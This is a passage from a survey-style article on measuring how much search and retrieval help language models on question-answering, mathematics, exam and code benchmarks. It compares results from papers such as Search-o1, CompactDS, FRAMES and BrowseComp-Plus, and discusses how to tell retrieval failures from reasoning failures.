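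Li and colleagues list 7,226 items, with code and an instruction as input and code as output. That describes a different task, in which a model carries out a refactoring. A tester could build such a task from the collection, but would need a new way to mark it, because programmers can carry out the same refactoring in slightly different ways. Ordinary tests would show that the program still works, but not that the model made the requested change. The task could involve retrieval if a model had to rename a function and find every file that uses it. The results would then depend on how the tester set up the search, and would not be comparable with a detector's score.

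### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that software engineers had checked. In February 2026, OpenAI said the benchmark was no longer useful because the models it examined had been trained on some of the tasks or solutions, and many tests rejected correct fixes. Of 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently, 59.4% had serious flaws in the tests or the description.

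The recommended replacement, SWE-bench Pro, has problems too. In a later audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of its tasks are broken.

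## Which families gain when the same system is given search?

CodeRAG-Bench measured the effect of documents within one family, code. To compare families, researchers can use the gain from search, which is a model's accuracy in the search condition minus its accuracy in the closed-book condition:

G = A(search) − A(closed-book)

Comparing scores with and without search is fair only if both runs use the same questions, prompts, grading and number of attempts. The gain also applies only to the model and search tool tested. For example, *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 did much worse with a third-party search tool than with its built-in search.

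As on PopQA, the gain is the share of answers that search corrects minus the share that it makes wrong. It can't exceed 100 − A(closed-book), because search can't correct an answer that was already right. Papers often report relative gains instead, as the ReasonIR paper did, and these look large when the starting score is low.

### Why scores from different papers cannot be subtracted

*Search-o1* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2025) and *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks* (Lyu, Duan and colleagues, 2025) both tested the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview on MATH500, a set of 500 MATH problems. Without search, the model scored 83.2% in *Search-o1* and 91.0% in Lyu and colleagues' paper, which copied the generation settings from *Search-o1* but used different prompts.

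With search, the scores were 86.4% for the first team and 94.0% for the second, a gain of about 3 points for each. Subtracting the first team's closed-book score from the second team's search score would give 10.8 points, but most of that difference is unrelated to search.

Prompts can differ even within one study. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) ran five commercial models with and without their vendors' search tools. A later code audit showed that GPT-5 mini had never received the shared instructions, which included a sentence discouraging searches. For three of the models, the runs with and without search also differed in other ways.

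The number of attempts also affects the measured gain. Wu, Sachan and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning*, built a system that retrieves short descriptions of how to solve a type of problem. It makes up to 30 attempts at each problem and keeps eight, favouring those with short reasoning because models tend to write more when they are unsure. It beat the same models without retrieval by 19.5% in relative terms. The lead fell to 8.9% when those models got the same number of attempts and the same selection rule, so about half of the gain came from the extra attempts and selection.

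### Search-o1 on eleven tests

Search-o1 works in a loop:

1. The model reasons about the question until it writes a search query between two special markers. The software then pauses it.
2. Bing returns up to ten results, and another program fetches the text of the pages.
3. In a separate run, the same model reads the pages together with the query and its reasoning so far, and writes down only what is useful.
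4. The software inserts this extract into the reasoning, and the model continues. It can search again whenever it wants.

Li, Dong and colleagues compared this with three simpler set-ups. In the closed-book runs, QwQ-32B-Preview had no documents. In standard retrieval, it got ten documents that Bing found for the original question. A plain search agent could write its own queries and choose pages to read, but it skipped the extraction in step 3.

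The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the gain over the closed-book run in brackets. The first six tests use exact match.

| Family | Test | Closed-book | Standard retrieval | Search agent | Search-o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-hop | Natural Questions | 23.0 | 29.6 (+6.6) | 33.6 (+10.6) | 34.0 (+11.0) |
| Single-hop | TriviaQA | 53.8 | 65.6 (+11.8) | 62.0 (+8.2) | 63.4 (+9.6) |
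| Multi-hop | HotpotQA | 25.4 | 34.2 (+8.8) | 43.0 (+17.6) | 45.2 (+19.8) |
| Multi-hop | 2WikiMultiHopQA | 34.4 | 35.6 (+1.2) | 58.4 (+24.0) | 58.0 (+23.6) |
| Multi-hop | MuSiQue | 9.0 | 10.6 (+1.6) | 13.6 (+4.6) | 16.6 (+7.6) |
| Multi-hop | Bamboogle | 38.4 | 55.2 (+16.8) | 52.0 (+13.6) | 56.0 (+17.6) |
| Multiple choice | GPQA Diamond | 58.1 | 58.6 (+0.5) | 61.6 (+3.5) | 63.6 (+5.5) |
| Mathematics | MATH500 | 83.2 | 84.8 (+1.6) | 85.0 (+1.8) | 86.4 (+3.2) |
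| Mathematics | AMC 2023 | 82.5 | 82.5 (0.0) | 85.0 (+2.5) | 85.0 (+2.5) |
| Mathematics | AIME 2024 | 53.3 | 50.0 (−3.3) | 56.7 (+3.4) | 56.7 (+3.4) |
| Code | LiveCodeBench | 33.0 | 24.1 (−8.9) | 26.8 (−6.2) | 33.0 (0.0) |

Search-o1 gained an average of 17 points on the multi-hop tests, 10 on the single-hop tests and 3 on mathematics. It gained 5.5 points on GPQA and nothing on LiveCodeBench.

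Standard retrieval clearly helped on Natural Questions, TriviaQA, HotpotQA and Bamboogle. It made little or no difference on GPQA, the three mathematics sets, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. It hurt on LiveCodeBench, where the model solved 27 of the 112 problems with retrieval and 37 without it.

Standard retrieval probably helped little on MATH because QwQ could already solve most of the problems without help, and little on 2WikiMultiHopQA because QwQ needed help there but a single search rarely reaches the second hop. Letting the model write its own queries raised the gain on 2WikiMultiHopQA from 1.2 points to 24. In their survey, Li and colleagues describe the limits of a single search as a general weakness of retrieving everything in advance, since the text may not match what the model needs as it reasons.

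Repeated searching made almost no difference on single-hop questions. Averaged over Natural Questions and TriviaQA, the search agent scored 47.8% and standard retrieval 47.6%.

A test can need search even when search raises scores only slightly. On MuSiQue, Search-o1 gained only 7.6 points and still got five out of six questions wrong, probably because it failed to find the facts or to connect them.

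Search-o1's mathematics gains include only one problem out of 30 on AIME 2024 and one out of 40 on AMC 2023. Its GPQA gain is 11 questions out of 198, which is within the margin of error. The search runs also had a small advantage. If a run with retrieval ended without a final answer, Li, Dong and colleagues used the closed-book answer instead, but closed-book runs had no fallback.

The gains also depend on the model. Qwen2.5-32B is the same size as QwQ but lacks QwQ's training in long reasoning. Standard retrieval raised Qwen2.5-32B's MATH500 score from 75.8% to 82.6% and its LiveCodeBench score by 3.6 points. As a search agent, however, it scored slightly lower on MATH500 than it did without documents.

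Search-o1's tests did not include web-browsing benchmarks, where search probably adds the most. *LiveBrowseComp* makes a fair comparison in that family, with four attempts at each question with search and four without.

### CompactDS, a filtered document store

Lyu and colleagues suspected that earlier studies had found little benefit from retrieval on exams and mathematics because they searched the wrong documents, often only Wikipedia. They built a much broader corpus, CompactDS, in four steps:

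1. They started with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Automatic filters, including one that rates educational value, cut it from 894 billion words to 172 billion.
2. They added Wikipedia, books, educational text from PDFs, mathematics pages, academic papers, program code and posts from question-and-answer forums. The total came to about 380 billion words.
3. They deleted paragraphs that overlapped heavily with a test question.
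4. They cut the rest into about 1.9 billion passages of up to 256 words.

A list of 768 numbers represents each passage's meaning, and the full lists would take up 5.4 terabytes of memory. Contriever therefore searches a compressed version, which fits in 456 gigabytes, and picks up to 1,000 candidates. GRIT-7B, a stronger retriever, then ranks these using uncompressed lists on disk. The best three or ten passages go into the prompt, with the most relevant one closest to the question.

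The table shows the percentage of correct answers for two Llama models with ten passages. AGIEval consists of questions from human exams such as the SAT and the LSAT. The 70B model's totals for MMLU and GPQA are weighted averages of its published subject scores.

| Test | Questions | 8B, closed-book | 8B, CompactDS | Gain | 70B, closed-book | 70B, CompactDS | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
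| MMLU | 5,700 | 68.9 | 75.3 | +6.4 | 81.5 | 84.3 | +2.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | 1,400 | 39.8 | 53.1 | +13.3 | 57.8 | 65.4 | +7.6 |
| AGIEval | 800 | 56.2 | 58.9 | +2.7 | 71.1 | 72.2 | +1.1 |
| MATH | 700 | 46.9 | 55.9 | +9.0 | 72.3 | 77.0 | +4.7 |
| GPQA | 448 | 29.9 | 32.4 | +2.5 | 61.2 | 57.2 | −4.0 |

The gains on MMLU-Pro and MATH are large enough to be convincing, but those on AGIEval and GPQA are smaller than the margin of error of 3 to 5 points.

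Lyu and colleagues also gave the 8B model one source at a time to find out which ones mattered. Educational text helped most on MMLU-Pro, adding 7.6 points. Mathematics pages added 5.8 points on MATH, while almost every other source left the MATH score unchanged or lowered it. The 2018 copy of Wikipedia that retrieval researchers often use added only 2.1 points on MMLU-Pro and lowered the MATH score by 0.8.

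Removing only the mathematics pages from the full store lowered the MATH score by 2.6 points. Removing one of the two collections of academic papers instead raised the average over all the tests by 0.8 points, so a larger store does not always give better results.

Google helped the 8B model less than CompactDS did, adding 3.0 points on MMLU-Pro and 4.5 on MATH, although many pages blocked automated access and the filter against leaked questions was stricter. The two sources were about equal with QwQ-32B-Preview. With a single round of retrieval, both raised its GPQA Diamond score from 58.1% to 63.1%, close to Search-o1's 63.6%. Standard retrieval had added only 0.5 points in the Search-o1 tests. Lyu and colleagues split web pages into chunks and kept the best matches, whereas the Search-o1 tests truncated long pages, which may explain some of the difference.

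### Newer models on exams, mathematics and code

*RAG over Thinking Traces Can Improve Reasoning Tasks* (Arabzadeh, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 60 AIME problems from 2025 and 2026, GPQA Diamond and 202 LiveCodeBench problems. Each model answered without documents, with CompactDS, and with results from Tavily, a commercial web search service.

Another kind of corpus was the written reasoning of an older Google model on 59,000 problems, mostly in mathematics. This text was cut into chunks that served as the documents. The table shows the closed-book percentage and the gain in points from each source.

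| Test | Model | Closed-book | CompactDS | Web search | Worked reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025–26 | GPT-5 | 86.7 | +1.6 | −3.4 | +5.0 |
| AIME 2025–26 | GPT-OSS-120B | 78.3 | +1.7 | −3.3 | +6.7 |
| AIME 2025–26 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.3 | +5.0 | +6.7 | +26.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5 | 83.8 | −1.0 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-OSS-120B | 70.7 | −3.0 | −11.1 | +1.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.3 | 0.0 | +2.5 | +2.0 |
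| LiveCodeBench | GPT-5 | 57.4 | +3.5 | +1.0 | +3.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | GPT-OSS-120B | 57.9 | −0.5 | +2.0 | +1.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.1 | +0.3 | +2.8 | +2.9 |

CompactDS and web search improved these models' scores little in any of the three families. Most of the changes are smaller than the margin of error, which is about 5 to 7 points on GPQA and LiveCodeBench and larger on AIME.

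Worked reasoning never lowered a score, but only Gemini 2.5 Flash's gain on AIME is large. The 16,000-token answer limit may explain part of that gain. On one AIME problem, all eight of Gemini's unaided attempts ended before reaching an answer, and a hint about the method may simply have let it finish within the limit.

Wu, Sachan and colleagues found that ordinary instruction-following models gained modestly from the CompactDS store, while reasoning models from the same families gained little or got worse. Qwen3-32B did worse on all six of their test sets, with losses ranging from 0.6 points on MATH500 to 19.8 on AIME 2025. Lyu and colleagues had found that QwQ gained from the same store with a different retriever, so the store alone does not determine whether a model gains or loses.

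### Do gains shrink as models know more?

In the CompactDS results, the 70B model gained less than the 8B model in every row, partly because it had fewer wrong answers left to correct. Dividing the gain G by the closed-book error rate, 100 − A(closed-book), accounts for this. On MATH, retrieval removed 17% of the errors for both models. On MMLU-Pro, it removed 22% for the 8B model and 18% for the 70B model. By this measure, the larger model benefited about as much as the smaller one, except on GPQA.

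The newest models have almost no room left to improve on GPQA Diamond. *Data-Centric Perspectives on Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists scores of 94.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 92.0% for GPT-5.4.

Larger models may also make less use of retrieved documents. *M4-RAG* (2025), which tests models on questions about images and culture in many languages, reports that retrieval helped small models, but the largest did as well or better without it.

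The pattern is different when the answers are too new or too obscure to be in the training data. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) tested how well models check claims, including many about facts that had changed. The models' closed-book scores were close, but search added 27.0 points for Qwen3-8B and 42.1 for the much larger GPT-OSS-120B. These scores leave out questions that a model declined to answer. The larger model had no advantage in knowledge here, so it was probably better at using what it found.

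Search can also help strong models on hard questions. *MERRIN* (2026) asks questions whose evidence is spread over web pages, including images and other media. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 24.7% without search and 40.1% with an agent that could search all of these sources. The same model also improved with search in all four set-ups that *PoTRE* (2026) tried on Humanity's Last Exam. On a professional finance test in the same paper, search added less than half a point for two other Gemini models, which the paper attributes to the test requiring judgement more than information.

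### Missing facts and worked examples

The simplest explanation for a gain is that search supplied a fact the model lacked. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) reports that retrieval helped on Natural Questions mostly when the text contained a single year, number or name. Asked when the first Australian prime minister was elected, a model answered 1977 without retrieval and 1901 with it. Retrieval helped little on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems.

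A missing fact can also block a longer derivation. Li, Dong and colleagues describe a chemistry question that asks for the number of carbon atoms in the product of a three-step reaction. The model was unsure of the structure of one compound, trans-cinnamaldehyde. A wrong guess would have caused errors in every later step, but the model found the structure with one search. This explanation fits the large gains on single-hop and multi-hop questions and the smaller ones on GPQA.

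This explanation fits the MATH results less well, because an encyclopedia did not help there and mathematics pages did. Models may instead be imitating worked examples. One GPQA question is about the share of hydrogen atoms in the second excited state in the atmosphere of Sirius. CompactDS's first stage found a passage about the temperature of Sirius that didn't mention hydrogen. After the second stage, the top passage was a solved problem about the first excited state, which a model could adapt.

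Arabzadeh and colleagues tested this explanation by retrieving either the older model's written reasoning or only its final solutions to the same problems. On AIME, all three models scored higher with the reasoning than with the solutions. GPT-5 scored 91.7% with the reasoning, 86.7% closed-book, and 81.7% with the solutions. On LiveCodeBench, however, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 56.4% with the solutions and 48.0% with the reasoning.

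Wu, Sachan and colleagues also gave reasoning models specially written hints. Advice on how to proceed helped more than facts did. Short hints worked best, since retrieving long stretches of someone else's reasoning often lowered scores. Their system stores 32 million small subproblems, each with a brief method for solving it.

### Irrelevant text

Unhelpful documents can turn a model's correct answers into wrong ones, as they did for GPT-3 on PopQA. Search-o1's LiveCodeBench results fit this pattern well. Standard retrieval lowered QwQ's score by 8.9 points, and the extraction step, which removes irrelevant text, returned it to its level without retrieval.

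Random passages are a more direct test because they can't contain much useful information. When Arabzadeh and colleagues put random passages in the prompt, GPT-5's scores changed by at most one point, while GPT-OSS-120B lost 5.0 points on AIME and 2.9 on LiveCodeBench. Retrieved passages could do more damage. With Stack Exchange posts, GPT-OSS-120B fell from 70.7% to 34.3% on GPQA, while the other two models' scores barely changed. A drop that large in one model may have another cause, such as answers that ended early.

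*Benchmarking Chinese Commonsense Reasoning with a Multi-hop Reasoning Perspective* (2025) tested five models on 100 questions of three or six hops. Search added 9.5 points on average, but two models gained little. When their searches found nothing relevant, they declined to answer questions they could answer without searching.

In medicine, retrieval harmed mainly small models. *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (2026) reports that Mistral-7B's score on medical multiple-choice questions fell from 75.7% to between 68.6% and 72.3% with retrieval, depending on the corpus. Models with 70 billion parameters or more stayed within two points of their closed-book scores.

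### Test questions in the store

Search may raise scores because the corpus contains the test questions and their answers. Lyu and colleagues tested this for Google by deleting every paragraph that shared 13 consecutive words with the question. On MMLU-Pro, the 8B model scored 39.8% without retrieval, 46.4% with Google, and 42.8% with Google after the deletion. More than half of the apparent gain came from text that overlapped with the questions. Some of that text may have been legitimate, such as a textbook passage with the same standard definition.

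The filter for CompactDS was looser, deleting a paragraph only if it and a question shared more than 70% of their 13-word runs. This catches a bare copy of a question but can miss a copy inside a longer text. For example, a 40-word question contains 28 such runs, and a 200-word paragraph contains 188. If the paragraph quotes the whole question and then solves it, they share 28 of 188 runs, or 15%, and the paragraph stays in the store.

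Leaked questions could account for some of the 13.3-point gain on MMLU-Pro, especially since educational text was the most useful source and many MMLU-Pro questions come from existing collections. They probably don't account for all of the gains, because in a check on eight of the sources, deleting the overlapping paragraphs lowered the MMLU-Pro score only slightly and raised the MATH score.

New problems avoid most of this difficulty. The AIME problems of 2025 and 2026 are newer than the problem collections in Arabzadeh and colleagues' corpus. When Wu, Sachan and colleagues limited Google to pages from before 2024, Qwen3-32B still gained 18.1 points on AIME 2025, although that is only five or six of the 30 problems.

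## How can a failure to find evidence be told from a failure to reason?

A wrong answer from a search system can have several causes, and an accuracy score doesn't distinguish them. For example, one question in the benchmark FRAMES notes that Leonardo DiCaprio once won the Oscar for best actor, and asks who won the costume design award sixteen years earlier. DiCaprio won at the 2016 ceremony, so the answer is Lindy Hemming, who won in 2000 for *Topsy-Turvy*. Suppose a system answers "Sandy Powell", who won in 1999. At least four things could have gone wrong:

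- The search never found the list of winners for 2000, so the model named a famous costume designer.
- The search found the list, but the model ignored it and answered from memory.
- The model combined the facts wrongly. It subtracted 16 from 2015, when DiCaprio's film *The Revenant* came out, and looked up the winner for 1999.
- The model stopped searching too soon. It found the date of DiCaprio's award and guessed the rest.

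Even a full log of the run may not show whether the search or the reasoning failed. If a model subtracts from the wrong year when working out the date of an awards ceremony, it searches for the wrong ceremony, and the log contains no page about the correct one, the 2000 awards. A tester who checks only whether the model found the right page would mistake this arithmetic error for a search failure.

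Tang and colleagues describe a similar problem with systems that reword a question before searching. A bad rewording weakens the answer without showing where the loss occurred, and the only way to check is to rerun the system without the rewording. The oracle condition is a similar rerun, except that the tester changes the documents.

### The four FRAMES scores

Krishna, Krishna and colleagues (2024) introduced FRAMES in *Fact, Fetch, and Reason* to test factual knowledge, retrieval and reasoning together. They first had a model write the questions, but more than 30% of its output contained made-up questions or answers. People then wrote 824 questions and listed the Wikipedia articles needed for each. About 36% of the questions need two articles, 35% need three, and a few need more than ten. The annotators removed yes/no questions and checked the answers again three months later, dropping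 the 5.5% that were no longer true.

Each question comes with its list of articles, so an oracle run is easy to set up. The table shows the scores of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024. A model marked the answers and agreed with human markers 96% of the time.

| Condition | Correct | Approximate number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 40.8% | 336 |
| One keyword search, four articles | 47.4% | 391 |
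| Repeated keyword search | 66% | 544 |
| Oracle | 72.9% | 601 |

Giving the model the right articles raised its score by 32.1 points over answering from memory. A single search raised it by 6.6 points, since it found only about 15% of the needed articles. Repeated search, with five rounds of five queries and up to ten articles per query, raised it by 25.2 points, nearly four fifths of the gain from having the right articles.

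### Splitting the remaining errors

After repeated search, 34% of the answers were still wrong, which is about 280 questions. In the oracle run, 27.1% were wrong, or about 223. The simplest split of the remaining errors is therefore

34.0 = 6.9 + 27.1

Better retrieval could fix the errors on 57 questions (6.9 percentage points), while the other 223 (27.1 points) need better reading or reasoning. By this estimate, only about a fifth of the remaining errors are failures to find evidence.

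The split assumes that the model also got every question right in the oracle run that it got right with search. If x questions were exceptions, better retrieval could fix 57 + x of the 280 errors, and 223 − x would remain. If x were 40, retrieval would account for 97 errors, or about a third. The published scores don't give x, but it is probably above zero, because the model did better on numerical questions with repeated search than with the right articles.

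The comparison also assumes that the two runs differ only in their documents, and that odd result probably arises because they don't. The model answered in a single step in the oracle run, but in the search run it saw examples of good query sequences and had instructions to think step by step. With similar instructions, the oracle run might well have scored higher, and retrieval would then account for more of the errors.

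The split also assumes that the listed articles are sufficient. This assumption is fairly safe for FRAMES, because annotators confirmed that each question could be answered from its articles.

About 80% of the errors in the oracle run were on questions that involve calculation, tables or a final conversion. One asks how many runs the West Indies vice-captain scored in the 1983 cricket World Cup, which requires reading a table carefully. Another asks for a date in Roman numerals. The oracle run can't show whether the model misread the table or read it correctly and then made a mistake.

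A model can also fail to find evidence because it writes poor queries. With plain instructions and two articles per query, repeated search reached about 52% accuracy. Krishna and colleagues found that the model's queries were too alike, and that it never corrected itself once it had gone in the wrong direction. Accuracy rose to 66% when they added the examples, told the model not to repeat queries, and fetched more articles. They used the same keyword retriever throughout, so some of the errors that looked like bad retrieval came from the model's queries.

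The split applies only to Gemini 1.5 Pro, the model tested. A current model would probably make fewer calculation errors, which would change the split.

### BrowseComp-Plus and its labelled documents

BrowseComp-Plus makes an oracle run possible on 830 BrowseComp questions because it labels their evidence and uses a fixed corpus of 100,195 documents. Each question has about six evidence documents, which support its clues, and about three of these contain the final answer. To make the corpus harder to search, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler ones, then added the pages Google returned for them.

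The agent's search tool returns five documents at a time and shows the first 512 tokens of each. Because people have labelled the evidence, a program can calculate evidence recall, the share of a question's evidence documents that the agent retrieved at any point in the run. The table compares three models with no retriever, the keyword retriever BM25, and Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a much stronger retriever that compares meanings. Search-R1 is an open model trained to search while it reasons.

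| Model | Retriever | Accuracy | Evidence recall | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 (32B) | None | 0.5% | | |
| Search-R1 (32B) | BM25 | 3.9% | 2.6% | 1.8 |
| Search-R1 (32B) | Qwen3 | 10.4% | 10.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | None | 3.9% | | |
| GPT-4.1 | BM25 | 14.6% | 16.4% | 10.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | Qwen3 | 35.4% | 36.9% | 8.7 |
| GPT-5 | None | 26.2% | | |
| GPT-5 | BM25 | 55.9% | 61.7% | 23.2 |
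| GPT-5 | Qwen3 | 70.1% | 79.0% | 21.7 |

With BM25, GPT-5 beat Search-R1 by 52 points. Both used the same documents and retriever, so the gap comes from the agents, but not from their reasoning alone. GPT-5 already led by nearly 26 points without any documents, and it ran 23 searches per question while Search-R1 ran fewer than two.

The two GPT-5 runs with search differ only in the retriever. The stronger retriever raised GPT-5's score by 14.2 points and reduced searches by about 1.5 per question. It raised GPT-4.1's score by 20.8 points, so the value of a retriever depends on the agent using it.

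In an oracle run, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 all the labelled documents for each question, and it answered 93.5% correctly. By the same arithmetic as for FRAMES, the errors it made with the stronger retriever split into

64.6 = 58.1 + 6.5

so the right documents would mend about 90% of them. Annotators checked the last 6.5% and confirmed that the documents did contain the answers.

A better retriever would not necessarily add those 58 points. With the same retriever, GPT-5 scored 35 points higher than GPT-4.1. An oracle run also removes much of the reasoning here. In the invented question about the vet who became an author, the hard part was choosing which clue to search first and eliminating about 80 candidates. A model given six pages about the right author only has to check that the clues fit. On BrowseComp, then, models often fail to find the evidence because their reasoning fails.

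*LiveBrowseComp* describes a control that removes all the labelled evidence from the corpus, leaving only the unhelpful documents. A model that still answers correctly probably relied on memory.

### Stopping too soon, and pages cut short

Qwen3-32B, an open model, could evidently answer from good evidence but stopped searching too soon. When given all the right documents, it scored 83.3%, only ten points below GPT-4.1, and 50 of its 139 errors occurred because the documents did not fit in its context window. When it had to search with the stronger retriever, it scored 10.4%, 25 points below GPT-4.1. It ran less than one search per question on average, although its instructions told it to use the search tool.

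Chen and colleagues also varied the reasoning effort of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B. It ran 2.2 searches per question and scored 24.9% at low effort, compared with 18.4 searches and 42.9% at high effort. More searching probably accounts for much of the gain, but the model also reasoned for longer, so the two effects can't be separated.

Evidence recall can also hide a retrieval failure, because it counts a document as found even if the model saw only its opening. For 13.5% of the questions, the answer does not appear in the first 512 tokens of any document that contains it. GPT-4.1's score rose from 35.4% to 43.6% when it could open whole documents, and it opened fewer than two per question. In a log of the earlier run, some of its errors would have looked as if the model had ignored evidence.

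### Does a small corpus make the test too easy?

In BrowseComp-Plus, models search a fixed corpus of 100,000 documents, which is tiny compared with the web and is guaranteed to contain the evidence. GPT-5 scored 59.9% when it searched with Google, about ten points lower than with the stronger retriever on the fixed corpus. BrowseComp-Plus scores should therefore not be compared with BrowseComp scores.

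Chen and colleagues checked whether corpus size changed their conclusions by adding web pages until the corpus had 9.8 million documents. With the stronger retriever, Qwen3-32B fell from 10.4% to 7.1% and Search-R1 from 10.4% to 8.3%. With BM25, both improved slightly. The ranking of the retrievers stayed the same, but these were the two weakest agents in the study, so the check provides little evidence about strong ones.

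*CORE* (2026), a paper on search agents, tests them on BrowseComp-Plus questions matched to a much larger, independent web collection of about 553 million documents. The test keeps a question only if the collection supports every step of its reasoning, which both programs and people check.

### Grading benchmarks by search-loop demand

Oracle runs show where a particular model fails. The October 2026 survey by Poudel and colleagues instead examines the tasks, grading benchmarks by how much they require a search loop.

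| Search-loop demand | Benchmarks | Reason for the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Low | TriviaQA, Natural Questions | One planned search is usually enough |
| Moderate | HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA, MuSiQue, FRAMES | The evidence is spread over several documents, but a system could fetch them in advance or read them all in one long prompt |
| High | BrowseComp, WebWalkerQA, SealQA, MERRIN | Later searches, clicks or choices of source depend on what the system has already seen |
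| Variable | GAIA | Some questions need browsing and others need different tools |

These grades are judgements based on how the benchmarks work, but some can be checked against results. The BrowseComp-Plus data provide a good test of the BrowseComp grade. When Chen and colleagues used each whole question as a single query, the stronger retriever's top 100 results included 47.7% of the evidence documents. GPT-5 saw about 109 results across 22 searches and found 79.0%.

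With BM25, the difference was far larger, at 4.7% for the single query and 61.7% for GPT-5. Writing new queries mattered more than retrieving a longer list of results. GPT-5 had some help from memory, though, since a model can guess the answer from its training and then search for it by name.

In the Search-o1 experiments, an agent that could search repeatedly did no better on single-hop questions than a system that searched once.

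Poudel and colleagues grade FRAMES as moderate, even though repeated search beat a single search by nearly 19 points, because a system could in principle plan all its searches at the start. Planning ahead works for a question about two named things, such as how many times faster one bird is than the fastest human, but it works less well when the second search depends on a date the model doesn't know.

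### Why three of the survey's families are missing

Poudel and colleagues' table does not include MMLU-Pro, MATH or LiveCodeBench. They call their list representative, so leaving out a benchmark doesn't amount to rating it "low", but their criteria suggest a reason. They count a system as combining reasoning with search only if it obtains evidence from outside and that evidence affects what it does next. Running a calculation or a program doesn't count. They also warn that a dataset can demand a lot of knowledge and many reasoning steps without testing search, which is a fair description of these three benchmarks.

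Li and colleagues' list reflects which scores system builders report. Poudel and colleagues asked what a task requires, which is the better question for measuring search.

The missing benchmarks also have no labelled documents, so a tester can't calculate evidence recall on them. When a system with search gets one of their questions wrong, the tester can read its log but has no list of the documents it should have found.

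### Testing the steps separately

Some benchmarks score the steps between the question and the answer. For *RAGCap-Bench*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected 5,000 to 6,000 logs from search agents and had language models turn them into multiple-choice questions. They discarded the 70% to 85% of questions on which all their test models chose the same option. Three specialists wrote the answer key for the remaining 255.

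The table shows the percentage of questions on which a model chose exactly the right options. The question counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| Step | What the model has to do | Questions | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning: narrowing | Pick the most efficient plan | 51 | 35.3 | 52.9 | 62.7 | 43.1 |
| Planning: broadening | Pick plans that cover the topic | 25 | 72.0 | 86.7 | 96.0 | 96.0 |
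| Extracting evidence | Pick out the useful web pages | 69 | 34.8 | 34.8 | 40.6 | 42.0 |
| Reasoning from evidence | Spot the faulty statements | 53 | 50.9 | 55.3 | 49.1 | 52.8 |
| Declining to answer | Recognise that the results are useless | 37 | 97.3 | 73.9 | 70.3 | 94.6 |
| Judging sources | Spot the less credible sources | 20 | 10.0 | 35.0 | 35.0 | 35.0 |

Every model did poorly at extracting evidence, which corresponds to finding a document and ignoring it. The strict marking exaggerates this weakness. DeepSeek-R1 chose exactly the right pages only 34.8% of the time, but its F1 score, which gives partial credit for overlapping choices, was 87.8. It was usually wrong about only one or two pages.

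Each group has few questions, so most differences between the models mean little. On the 53 reasoning questions, for instance, each score has a margin of error of about 13 points. Declining is the right choice on every question that tests for it, so a model that always refused to answer would score 100% on that group.

Such a test is fast. Lin and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 finished it about 50 times faster than a full search benchmark of similar size. They also found that reasoning models with higher scores on it did better on complete search tasks. But the model never writes a query, so the test can't detect searches that fail because the query was badly worded.

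### Finding the step where an agent fails

*AgenticRAGTracer* (You, Yu and Zhang, 2026) lets the agent control its own searches and provides shorter versions of each long question. One chain starts by asking what type of church people had established in Amherst, Victoria, by 1857 (Wesleyan). The two-hop question then asks which theological perspective this type of church is associated with (Arminianism). If a model fails a four-hop question, the tester can check whether it can answer the two-hop and three-hop versions.

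Language models wrote the benchmark's 1,305 questions, and three people checked each one. A question stayed in only if a model failed it whenever any one of its supporting documents was missing. The table covers the 84 hardest questions, each of which chains four facts.

| Model | Exact match | Correct according to a model judge | Steps when right | Steps when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 22.6% | 39.3% | 4.5 | 8.3 |
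| o4-mini | 21.4% | 34.5% | 4.7 | 7.8 |
| Grok-3 | 4.8% | 10.7% | 4.4 | 5.5 |
| GPT-4o | 4.8% | 7.1% | 3.8 | 4.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4.8% | 7.1% | 4.2 | 2.8 |

Successful runs took about four steps, the number the questions require. When GPT-5 failed, it usually ran about twice as long, while DeepSeek-R1 tended to stop early. The two models therefore need different fixes. But the number of steps may be a symptom of failure rather than its cause, since an agent that can't find a fact has a good reason to keep looking.

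You et al. trace most failures to the initial plan. In one example, the question concerns a football player, the team against which he kicked his sixth game-winner, and that team's home city. The model included the sixth game-winner in its search for the player, then added an unnecessary step about the first professional team he had faced. Every later search followed from that mistaken plan.

They also suggest that GPT-4o did badly because it requested too few documents, between one and two per search. GPT-5 usually requested between three and five. This can't be the whole explanation, because Grok-3 requested nearly five documents per search and also got only 4.8% of the four-hop questions exactly right.

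*AgentHop* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) divides accuracy into four parts: retrieval, synthesis, tool use and resource management. Its 1,011 multiple-choice questions are about scientific papers that cite one another. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were within one point of each other in accuracy, but Opus retrieved more of the evidence and Sonnet was better at combining it.

### Planting a fault on purpose

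All these methods depend on someone correctly identifying the step that caused the failure. Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026), in *When Failures Propagate*, tested how reliable that is by creating failures with a known cause:

1. Take a question that the agent answered correctly.
2. Spoil one step, for example by replacing the retrieved documents with irrelevant ones.
3. Let the agent continue from there and choose its own later searches.
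4. If the final answer is wrong, ask a diagnostic method which step was spoiled.

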